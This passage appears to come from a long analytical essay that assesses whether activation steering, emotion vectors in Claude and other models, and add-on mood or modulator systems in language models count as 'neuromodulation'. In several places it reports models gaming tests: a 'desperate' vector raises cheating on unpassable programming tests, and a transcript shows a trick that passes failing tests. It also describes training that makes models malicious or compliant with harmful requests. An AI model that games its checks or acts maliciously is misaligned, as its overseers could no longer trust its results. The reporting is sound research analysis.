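Li, Bai and colleagues looked for six "functional metacognitive states", meaning internal variables about the model's own situation. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts, with the same question in both prompts but a different sentence before it. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 235 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout.

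They trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Average accuracy in the best layer rose from 63% in the smallest model to 85% in the 14-billion-weight model and almost 100% in the two larger Qwen models. Llama-4-Scout reached 74%. They took a direction for each state from the probe's weights, scaled it to length 1, and generated answers to maths questions with the direction subtracted, left out and added.

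The table shows how much a behavioural score changed when the direction was added rather than subtracted. A positive number means the behaviour changed as predicted.

| State | First prompt / second prompt | 14B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Scored answer / a friend's casual question | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-assessed capability | Expert / small, error-prone model | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.44 |
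| Perceived risk | Safety-critical / no stakes | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.49 |
| Computational effort | Answer only / full reasoning | −0.14 | +0.44 | +1.13 |
| Audience expertise | PhD researcher / five-year-old | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Intentionality | Precise answer / free exploration | +0.02 | +0.13 | −0.31 |

The "effort" direction points towards less effort, since its first prompt asks for only the answer. In the 30-billion-weight model, adding it instead of subtracting it shortened answers by 28%, from 680 words to 491, while accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. In the 14-billion-weight model, the capability direction raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. The probe could detect audience expertise with 83% accuracy at 14 billion weights and 99% at 30 billion, yet steering it alone did almost nothing there. Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a state without using it.

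These results are weaker than they sound. Each accuracy figure comes from 16 questions, so the rise from 81% to 88% is one more correct answer, 14 instead of 13. The rise from 25% to 44% compares opposite injections. Without steering, the same model got 38%, so adding the direction again gained one correct answer. That model's answers were only about 150 words long. A limit of 256 tokens per answer made the results of an early run of the 30-billion-weight model misleading. If the smaller model had a similar limit, some of its wrong answers may have been unfinished.

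The directions also don't behave consistently. Only 7 of the 18 changes in the table went the predicted way, and no state produced the predicted change in all three models. The capability direction made the 14-billion-weight model hedge less but the 30-billion-weight model hedge more. Audience expertise had a sizeable effect in the largest model, but it was the opposite of the one predicted. Part of the inconsistency may come from the size of the injected vector. Xenos and colleagues point out that residual-stream vectors vary greatly in length between layers and models, so an addition of fixed length can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another.

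Li, Bai and colleagues also added all six directions at once while the models answered 16 factual questions. Across all five models, 16 of the 30 scores moved as predicted, about what chance would give. But five of the six moved as predicted in the 30-billion-weight model and four in the largest, which the researchers take as evidence that the states are independent and that larger models have clearer versions of them.

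It is also unclear whether the probes detect states at all. In the 30-billion-weight model, the effort probe had perfect accuracy after the first layer, where it may have been detecting the wording of the instruction. The probes transferred from maths and general-knowledge questions to a new set of factual questions, but the new prompts used the same framing sentences. The layer-by-layer accuracies for the largest model and Llama-4-Scout are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they were calculated from as few as seven test prompts.

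### Changed gain or changed output?

Li, Bai and colleagues did not measure gain. They measured only the model's output, using behavioural scores that are weighted counts of features such as words, headings and hedging phrases. They also used a language model as an evaluator, which they list as a limitation because its own internal states might vary along with the ones they were studying. To measure gain, they would have needed something like the scaling test, which also varies the strength of the input.

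Suppose a model normally writes 100 words for each step a maths problem requires. A direction for brevity might shorten every answer by 100 words, or it might cut the words per step by a quarter.

| Steps required | Unsteered | 100 words removed | Gain reduced by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 words | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 words | 300 | 300 |
| 8 | 800 words | 700 | 600 |

The two effects look identical on four-step problems, and an average over 16 assorted questions can't separate them either. The 28% cut therefore shows that the output changed, but not whether the gain did.

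A second problem is that effective steering may not resemble anything the model does by itself. Shih and colleagues studied vectors that restore a task, such as translation into Spanish, when the worked examples in the prompt have been scrambled. They compared each vector with the change in activations that correct examples produce at the same place. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Scaled down to the natural size, they had little effect. This comparison covers only one task in each model, and they had chosen settings where steering worked well. But the effects of such large doses are little evidence of what happens at the strengths a model normally uses.

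### Multiplying instead of adding

Some interventions change gain by design. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) multiplied activation vectors by learned factors:

h′ = (1 + βs)h

Here s is the factor learned for one site and β is the overall strength. This is the rule (1 + m)x from the discussion of modulation, with βs in place of m. It lengthens, shortens or reverses the activation already at a site.

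Scaling can still change an answer. In the sentence "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to", the learned factors strengthened the activations at "Tom" and weakened some of those at "Anne", which favoured the correct answer, "Tom". Reversing the sign of β favoured "Anne". On two simple tasks in GPT-2 Small, scaling was about as good as added vectors at switching the answer without affecting unrelated words. The factors selected between names already in the text, much as a modulator can select one of a circuit's rhythms.

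But a 19-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL requires 912 separate factors, one for each token position in each layer. That is far fewer than the 1,459,200 numbers in the equivalent set of added vectors, but the factors are still local adjustments that share only β. Some factors can also make 1 + βs negative, in which case the rule no longer counts as modulation.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a simpler method, which multiplies the value vectors of chosen tokens in the key-value cache. Applying a factor of 2 to a system prompt doubles what later tokens receive from each prompt token at a given attention weight. This is a better example of artificial gain control than adding a direction, because the factor adds no content of its own.

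### Twenty turns

A vector that a program adds at every token is a constant setting, so it gets a partial score for persistence. Its effect is not constant, though, because of the key-value cache.

When v is added at layer 20, the later layers compute that token's keys and values from a residual stream that contains v, and the cache stores them. At the next token, v is added again, and the model also reads the altered keys and values of the earlier tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how this effect builds up across layers and tokens until it damages the text. A drug builds up similarly when doses arrive faster than the body clears them.

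Xenos and colleagues tested steering over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They ran 30 conversations for each method, on five concepts such as islands and pharmaceutical regulation, with replies of up to 300 tokens. A judge model rated whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. Each cell gives the average for the first three turns, then the average for the last three.

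| Method | Expressed the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference of averages | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered direction | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The simple vector and the system prompt failed in different ways, which the last column doesn't show. With the simple vector, the model expressed the concept as often at the end as at the beginning, but it had fallen into loops of repeated text. With the system prompt, the model stayed fluent, but the prompt's influence faded.

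Accumulation in the cache would explain the repetition, and Xenos and colleagues mention the cache when discussing it. But they didn't run the same conversations with the steered entries removed, so the repetition could have another cause. The model also reads its own earlier replies, and repetitive text encourages more repetition. The model lost much less fluency with the filtered direction under the same conditions, so accumulation doesn't severely reduce fluency for every vector.

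The cache also allows an effect to continue after the injection stops. Belitsky and colleagues used vectors that encourage step-by-step reasoning to change the stored keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt. They made this change once, then let the model write normally. Llama 3.2 3B's score on a set of science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering left it at 74.2%. On maths problems, the same edit lowered its score slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. An edit like this works much as a prompt does, since later tokens have to attend to it, and its effect probably fades in the same way.

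### Who sets the dose?

A fixed α fails on state-dependence, as oxotremorine did in the crab experiments, because someone outside the system chooses the dose.

Some methods calculate the strength of the injection from the model's current activations. Xenos and colleagues add a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the length of the token's vector. At a fraction of 0.3, a token vector of length 50 receives an addition of length 15, and one of length 200 receives 60. The strength varies with the activations, but the researcher still chooses the fraction, and the length of a vector isn't a condition like uncertainty or recent failure.

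Stoehr and colleagues extended the method with DynScalar, in which a learned function calculates each scaling factor from the activation vector that the factor will multiply. This let the method work on prompts of different lengths, because the right factor no longer depended on a word's position. In one test, DynScalar found the correct name even though the name had moved. On new examples of a task about capital cities, its score for switching answers was −0.30, where 0 is perfect, compared with −1.57 for fixed factors. When the wording of the prompts changed, its score dropped to −2.10, little better than the −2.66 for fixed factors.

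DynScalar gets a partial score for state-dependence. The model's activations set the factors, but the factors seem to reflect which word plays which part in a particular kind of sentence, not a state common to many topics. The factors are also local, and the program recalculates them at each site, so they are neither broadcast nor persistent. A controller that measured the model's uncertainty and adjusted α slowly would come much closer to qualifying. So would a direction that the model activates by itself, as some models do with directions for emotions.

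### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues introduced "preventative steering" in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The method adds the vector for an unwanted trait while a model trains on data that would teach the trait, then removes the vector after training. Surprisingly, the resulting model usually shows less of the trait than it would have if trained without the vector.

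Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers to ordinary questions and had a judge model score the result for malice from 0 to 100. With moderately malicious data, the score was 34.3 after normal training and 1.3 after training with preventative steering. With more extreme data, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. The effect depended on the direction, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the malice that normal training produced and a sycophancy vector left 95%. These controls serve the same purpose as swapping an ordinary word in a prompt, so the effect on learning is clearly more than a side effect of disturbing the activations.

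Grant and colleagues also measured which way training pushed the activations. Normally, the malicious data pushed them further along the malice direction. With the vector already added, the activations contained more malice than fitting the data required, and training pushed them away from it. The cosine similarity between the push and the malice direction was small in both cases, but it changed sign, from 0.012 to −0.021. When the researchers forced the push to point away from malice, without any steering, the score after a shorter training run was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it towards malice during training on harmless data, the score was 97.7.

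This looks like the modulator M turning negative in the three-factor rule. It can't fully explain the protection, much of which remained when this part of the push was removed during preventative steering (the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2). Like an inoculation prompt, the vector is also more selective than M, because it reverses learning mainly along one direction and lets other learning continue.

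Adding a vector during training can suppress an unwanted trait, but how well it preserves the other things the model learns varies. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 recent facts. Training raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it more likely to invent things. Adding a hallucination vector during training returned invention to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector after training, as in ordinary steering, reduced invention by the same amount but left accuracy at only 37%. Grant and colleagues found a larger loss. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, a vector strong enough to substantially reduce the malice also cut the model's use of capitals from 99% to 51%.

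The vector's name doesn't always indicate what it prevents. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained the same Qwen model on data full of invented claims, which also made it comply with 72.3% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding the hallucination vector at the highest strength reduced this to 4.4%, but the model's hallucination score was still 77.3%. Each result comes from a single run. They steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain why the vector reduced hallucination so much less here.

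Injected directions meet the plasticity criterion only during training, when they affect how much a model learns and what it learns.

### The scores for injected directions

| Criterion | Topic direction | Manner direction | Learned scaling (DynScalar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Persistence | Partial | Partial | Fail |
| Modulation | Fail | Partial | Partial |
| State-dependence | Fail | Fail | Partial |
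| Plasticity | Untested | Pass, for training only | Untested |

Injected directions pass for broadcast on the assumption that the program adds the vector at every token. A manner prompt passed for modulation, but a manner direction gets only a partial score because it often brings a topic with it and because the strengths at which it works can be far outside the model's normal range. A direction that doesn't bring a topic with it might pass the content test at a moderate strength.

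Some steering can fairly be called "artificial neuromodulation" in the same sense as adding proctolin to a dish of neurons, since in both cases someone outside the system chooses what to add and how much. The term doesn't fit steering in general, because injecting a direction can also make a model talk about a particular subject, such as a bridge. An experiment that measures gain is still needed to support the claim that steering works by changing gain.

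## Do directions that the model activates itself qualify?

In steering, someone chooses a direction and how much of it to add. A model also activates such directions as it reads and writes, and its own computation then sets the level. A self-activated direction can therefore meet the state-dependence criterion, which a fixed injection fails. The best-studied examples are directions for emotions.

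### 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 12 short stories about each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the 205,200 stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

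They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average over its own stories minus the average over all the emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the topics should largely cancel out. This avoids the problem Xenos and colleagues found when most example texts shared a topic. The researchers also removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary during emotionally neutral dialogues.

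The level of an emotion at a given token is the cosine similarity between its vector v and the residual stream h:

level = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way. Most of the measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors differ mainly along an axis from negative to positive emotions. Positions on this axis correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, before any training as an assistant, and got 0.72. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.83 for two smaller open models, so the pattern is not unique to Claude. But Hollowell also found a correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's lookup table, before any layer had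 processed the input. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the meanings of individual words, and the pattern can't show that a model uses the vectors as signals.

### What sets the level

In one experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Only the number of milligrams varied, and the level of "afraid" just before the reply rose with the dose. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The level of "terrified" was higher after 8,000 milligrams than after 1,000, although the user expressed no fear in either case. The difference between doses was not clear in early layers but was clear in late ones, especially at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

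The level can also follow the system's own situation. In a long programming session, the "desperate" direction became more active when the model wrote in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. In another transcript, it rose as the model repeatedly failed a set of tests and fell after the model found a trick that passed them. A shrinking token budget and repeated failures are the kinds of internal state the criterion is about. But two transcripts don't show how reliably the level follows such conditions.

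The same vectors respond to other people's emotions, so they are active both when the model reads about a frightened character and when it writes a frightened reply. In dialogues, the model has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no set reserved for the Assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the vectors may therefore be closer to beliefs about how various characters feel.

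The vectors still meet the state-dependence criterion, because the model computes their level and the same condition activates them across many subjects. But anyone using the level to measure the system's own situation should take it from text the model writes as the Assistant, not from a story it is reading.

### Emotional words and changed choices

To see what a vector contributes directly to the next word, Sofroniew and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that produces the logits. This leaves out any effect the vector might have through the layers in between.

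| Vector | Some of the tokens it raises most |
|---|---|
| Desperate | "desperate", "urgent", "bankrupt" |
| Sad | "grief", "tears", "lonely" |
| Afraid | "panic", "terror" |
| Angry | "anger", "rage", "fury" |

This is evidence that the vectors drive the output. A vector that adds to the logit of "grief" does so whatever the input, like the injected vector that made "shell" the most likely word. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) found the same tendency in Llama 3.1 8B, where 57 of the 171 vectors had their own emotion word among the 20 tokens they raised most. With about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, fewer than one vector would do so by chance.

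The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating first used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model on half of the activities by adding a vector at the tokens that described them. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

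This doesn't settle whether the vectors modulate or drive. Adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity might change how strongly the model responds to the activity, or it might act like an extra word that calls the activity blissful.

Better evidence of modulation comes from programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with the "desperate" vector, it cheated in about 5% of answers at the most negative strength and about 70% at the most positive. In one steered transcript, the model cheated but its text showed no visible sign of desperation. The vector had changed the model's strategy, while the task still determined what the model wrote about.

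The strengths used in the cheating experiment are also closer to natural levels. By Hong's reading of the original charts, natural levels in the dose experiment and others like it stayed between about −0.08 and 0.08. The cheating transcript came from adding a vector 5% as long as the average residual stream, which would raise the level by about 0.05 if added at a single layer. The preference experiment used vectors half as long as the stream, enough to raise the level by about 0.45.

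Hong's attempt to repeat the preference experiment in Llama shows how much results can vary between models or methods. The directions' natural levels predicted preferences about as well as in Claude, but steering had tiny effects, and only 3 of 35 emotions had an effect with the expected sign. For example, steering with "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong suggests that positive emotions made Llama mark down harmful activities so heavily that the average fell, and that the effects were small because Llama's preferences are weaker. But by Hong's figures, the range of Llama's scores was 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which can't explain a positive effect 46 times smaller. Hong also steered one layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered several.

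None of these experiments measured gain. It could be measured with a method from animal research, one that Williams describes. An animal learns to approach one cue for a reward and to avoid another that brings punishment, and then meets a cue halfway between them. Animals in a negative state more often treat the ambiguous cue as the bad one. Their state changes their response to the cue without supplying the cue itself, as a modulator should. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews, including the one on emotion vectors, tested for this bias in a language model.

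### The search for a lasting state

Emotional context can affect a model's activations after the words that supply it. In one experiment, a user married for ten years writes that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In early layers, the level of "happy" differed between the versions mainly at "hard" or "good". In late layers, a small difference remained throughout the description of the party, and it was much larger at the colon before the reply.

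The levels at that colon also predict the tone of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as one from a user who is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about. The levels at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average levels over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for the levels at the end of the user's message. The model computes the levels again at every token, and the same conversation could produce similar levels each time, so the correlation doesn't show that the model stored the levels and carried them through the reply.

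The researchers therefore looked for a signal that indicates a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment. They generated dialogues whose opening passage gave a character one of 15 emotions. They trained a linear probe to identify the emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

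| What the character does | Probe accuracy on new dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

All five results are far above chance, but the probe did worst on neutral topics, where a lasting state would be most informative. It also failed on ordinary documents, where its activations were weak overall and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues think it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They conclude that if the model has a lasting emotional state for each character, that state is either nonlinear, which a linear probe would miss, or implicit in the stored keys and values, from which attention can recall it when needed.

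Hollowell's replication can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it examined only the residual stream and did not test whether emotional context carries over. But its results show that the level at a single token is a noisy measure of emotion, so a sudden drop may not mean that the emotion has gone. Among the documents that activated a vector most strongly, 148 contained the vector's own emotion word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9 of them. About half of the vectors had their highest peak on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the".

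### Can recall replace persistence?

A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that brains use recurrent activity and neuromodulators to maintain such states, whereas a transformer can look back at the news whenever it is relevant. They suggest that it may be wrong to expect a transformer's emotions to persist.

Any lasting emotion in an ordinary transformer has to depend on recall, because only the text and the key-value cache carry over from one token to the next. Such an emotion can still meet the persistence criterion, which doesn't require a particular mechanism, just as the broadcast criterion doesn't require diffusion.

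Recall and a slow signal behave differently when the subject changes. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. After 100 tokens they ask to convert 12 inches to centimetres, and after 200 they ask what to do with the dog's basket. The table compares a slow signal that has a time constant of 50 tokens with recall that occurs only when the death is relevant.

| Text | Slow signal | Recall when relevant |
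|---|---|---|
| News of the death | 1 | 1 |
| Converting inches | 0.13 | Near 0 |
| The dog's basket | 0.02 | Near 1 |

The slow signal still slightly affects the unrelated conversion but has almost disappeared by the time the dog comes up again. Recall has no effect on the conversion and returns when the dog is mentioned.

One of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments looks more like recall than neuromodulation. The text described two people with different emotions and then mentioned each again. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, for example, the level of "calm" rose again in later layers while the level of the other person's emotion stayed low. A model could retrieve the friend's job or home town in the same way. A neuromodulator would also have affected the processing of text unrelated to the friend.

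The anniversary experiment can't separate the two patterns, because the party was relevant to the couple's marriage. A better experiment would follow an emotional message and a neutral one with the same unrelated task, and measure how long the layers' updates differ. If they differed for hundreds of tokens, and by more than they do when an ordinary word is swapped, repeated recall would be having the same effect as a persistent signal. The comparison with a word swap is needed because Xiang found that even a one-word change to a prompt leaves a trace that fades slowly. The effect could last at most until the end of the conversation, when the activations reset, as *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) notes.

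*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a commentary from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in a biological brain. It suggests that we can learn more from the process of analysing a system whose parts are all open to inspection. Inferences from brains to models need similar caution, since a brain's use of slow chemistry to maintain a mood doesn't mean that a transformer needs an equivalent.

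### Traces of a user's emotion

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) measured how long a user's emotion remains detectable while a model replies. Zhang and Zhong gave Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B messages that were neutral or expressed one of six emotions, and let the models write up to 512 tokens. They then used a probe to predict the emotion of the original message from the model's activations at different points in the reply.

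The probe's accuracy declined over the first 400 tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded sooner. Disgust also faded much faster than anger, although the models' representations of the two largely overlap.

These traces could come from something other than a stored state. The user's message stayed in the context throughout, so attention could retrieve the emotion from it again at any token. The probe could also have picked up the tone of the reply. Zhang and Zhong suggest that anger and fear last longest because the model keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone, which would leave clues in its wording. The probe also received each token's position in the reply, so it could have used one pattern at token 10 and a different one at token 300, and succeeded at both without a single signal that lasted from one to the other.

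A researcher could separate these explanations by feeding the model the same reply after an angry message and after a joyful one, and blocking attention to the message after the reply's first 100 tokens. The reply's tone would be the same in both cases, and later tokens could not attend to the message directly. Any difference the probe still detected at those later tokens would have to come from the cache entries for the first 100, which the model computed while it could still attend to the message.

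### Emotions during training

No one has yet measured whether the level of a self-activated emotion vector affects what a model learns. Sofroniew and colleagues examined transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning and found that emotion vectors were active during training. The "frustrated" vector was active when a program's interface didn't respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector was active when the data seemed contradictory. Most of the strong activations, however, came from emotional text that the task called for or that the model was reading.

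The study also found that training changed the signal, whereas the plasticity criterion requires the signal to change the learning. Training Claude as an assistant raised the levels of emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those of "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

A direction linked to reward seems a more promising candidate. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained on a maze that rewarded some moves and punished others. The researchers extracted a direction for each outcome and found that both lie along an axis that existed before this training. The axis seems to estimate how well the system is doing relative to its goals. According to Williams, it also varies with whether the model gets maths questions right.

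This resembles dopamine's response to outcomes, but the axis may not share dopamine's role in learning. Williams points out that the reward in this kind of training comes from outside the model and changes the weights directly, so no internal representation has to pass it on. The maze study offers no evidence that the axis influences these weight changes.

Preventative steering shows that an injected direction can affect learning, so one that the model activates itself might too. The paired training step used to test other signals would also test this, leaving the direction at its natural level in one run and holding it at its average in the other. Altering a random direction by the same amount would be a control.

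### The score for emotion directions

Emotion vectors get a partial score for broadcast, which is generous. An emotion vector at a given token is available to all the later layers, and to later tokens through attention. But the model computes a separate level at each token, and the level can be high for one phrase and low for the next, so it is doubtful that there is one common signal. Nor has anyone changed the level at one token and tested whether the effect spreads further than that of an ordinary word.

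Persistence also gets a partial score, because emotional context affects later tokens, but perhaps only where it is relevant. Modulation gets a partial score too, because the vectors can change a model's strategy but also promote emotional words directly.

| Criterion | Emotion directions |
|---|---|
| Broadcast | Partial |
| Persistence | Partial |
| Modulation | Partial |
| State-dependence | Pass |
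| Plasticity | Untested |

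## What would have to be added to a language model for it to qualify?

Emotion directions follow a model's state, but they may not share one common signal, and nobody has shown that they last when the subject changes. A programmer can add both a common signal and a way for it to last. Several engineers have built explicit modulators, mostly outside language models, and their results give an idea of how hard each criterion is to meet.

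### Point sources in a small network

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, tried to prevent it by imitating a chemical that spreads through one region of a brain. Their networks had 33 units, each with a position on a flat map. Each network controlled a simulated forager that had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. These foods differed between summer and winter, and the seasons alternated for three years.

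Each season had its own point source, at opposite sides of the map. When the forager ate something in summer, the summer source took the value 1 if the food was nutritious and −1 if it was poisonous, while the winter source stayed at 0. The signal reached every unit within a distance of 1.5 and grew weaker further from the source. Each connection then changed by

Δw = 0.002 × m × a(i) × a(j)

where a(i) and a(j) are the activities of the two connected units and m is the signal at the receiving unit. This is the three-factor rule with a location added, since m was 0 for any unit out of range.

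In the comparison networks, m came from special units through direct connections. A program evolved both types for 20,000 generations, in 50 separate runs per condition, and Velez and Clune tested the best network from each run in 80 new environments. These are the medians:

| Measure | Point sources | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Times the network knew both seasons' answers, out of 400 | 395 | 84 |
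| Known answers retained from the season before | 91.8% | 29.6% |
| Score with learning switched off, out of 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The figure of 395 fell to 381 when evolution also penalised connections. Even the figure of 84 overstates the result, because all 84 came from the 14 of 80 environments in which both seasons happened to have the same answers. A network that has learned only one season scores 0.75.

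The signal from the point sources gets a partial score for broadcast because its reach was limited. That limit is also why the point sources worked. Summer feedback changed connections near the summer source and left those near the winter source alone. A signal that covered the whole network would probably not have protected the winter connections, so an engineer who wants to prevent forgetting may have good reason not to broadcast widely.

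It meets the modulation and plasticity criteria because it scales weight changes without adding anything to the output. It fails the persistence criterion because the program sets a new value for each food item and assumes that the chemical has already spread. It partly meets the state-dependence criterion, since the result of the forager's own choice sets the signal, but the researchers chose each source's location and season. In preliminary experiments, evolving the positions of the modulatory units proved difficult. The design therefore requires someone to know how the tasks divide up before the network learns them.

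### A mood stored outside the model

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model with 7 billion weights a slowly changing mood, which a separate program stored as three numbers: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). At every turn, a word-list program estimated the mood of the current exchange, â. The simpler update rule moves the stored mood a towards that estimate:

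a(t+1) = a(t) + α(â(t) − a(t))

The other rule adds a velocity u and an inertia μ:

u(t+1) = μu(t) + (1 − μ)(â(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + u(t+1)

Suppose μ is 0.8, the mood is at rest at 0, and the estimate jumps to 1 and stays there. The mood moves to 0.20, 0.52, 0.87 and 1.18, overshooting the estimate before it swings back. These swings shrink to 37% of their size in about 9 turns. With μ at 0.95, this takes about 39 turns, which is longer than the 25-turn conversation in the experiment.

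The scripted conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran each version five times and recorded whether valence became positive again after its lowest point. The last column shows how much the path down differed from the path back up.

| Version | Runs that recovered | Area between the two paths |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Simple rule, α = 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
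| Inertia of 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Inertia of 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Both columns describe the stored numbers, not the model's replies. A rule with inertia produces a lag whatever the model writes, so the growing area mostly follows from the equations. The simple rule is more informative. With α at 1, it becomes a(t+1) = â(t), so the stored mood is the previous turn's estimate with no smoothing. The main difference from the first version is that the program passes this mood to the model, so the recovery is the best sign in the experiment that the mood changed what the model wrote. In a separate check, Subaharan also saw differences in tone when the model answered one fixed prompt under different moods.

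The program writes the three mood values into an instruction in the prompt. This instruction is a manner prompt that the program rewrites at each turn, much like the corrections Leins and colleagues used to keep a model in its role. It meets the criteria for broadcast and modulation for the same reasons as other manner prompts, provided the model doesn't start discussing its mood. The versions with inertia also meet the criterion for persistence. State-dependence gets only a partial score because a word list responds to a conversation's subject as well as its mood, so a calm discussion of a famine would probably register as unpleasant. The experiment also used only one conversation.

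This addition needs only a few extra tokens per turn and no retraining. But when the stored mood had too much inertia, it stayed negative long after the conversation had become friendly.

### Four channels named after chemicals

*ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system that stores facts from earlier conversations for a language model to use later. One component has four channels. Noradrenaline is supposed to set a learning rate, dopamine how much the system explores, serotonin how patiently it consolidates memories, and acetylcholine how much it attends to new information. Each channel has a resting level of 0.5. Events cause bursts that lose half their strength every five minutes, and a rise in dopamine lowers serotonin.

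The engine is designed to produce a slow signal that follows the system's state, but it modulates nothing because no code requests its four outputs. In the corrected version of October 2026, which followed an audit of the earlier one, Bering reports that none of these outputs reaches any other part of the working system.

The published measurements came from substitutes for the engine. In a simulation of forgetting, removing the "neuromodulator" component reduced memory quality by 0.1% under moderate conditions, 34.8% under harder ones and 83.0% under the hardest. The component made new memories stronger by a random amount and slowed their decay by a quarter when arousal was high. Slower decay will help in any simulation where facts fade quickly, whether or not the component that causes it is called a neuromodulator.

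Another test put a separate copy of the engine through 1,000 random events to see whether its levels stayed near 0.5. On average, the channel furthest from its resting level was 0.469 away, out of a possible 0.5. Dopamine and serotonin did move in opposite directions, as the code requires. ZenBrain's question-answering benchmark results don't test the engine either, because a separate scoring program of about ninety lines produced them.

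| Criterion | Point sources | Stored mood with inertia | ZenBrain's engine, as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Partial | Pass | Fail |
| Persistence | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Modulation | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| State-dependence | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| Plasticity | Pass | Untested | Fail |

ZenBrain's engine fails on persistence because it has no target whose processing could stay altered.

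### The Neuro-Vesicles specification

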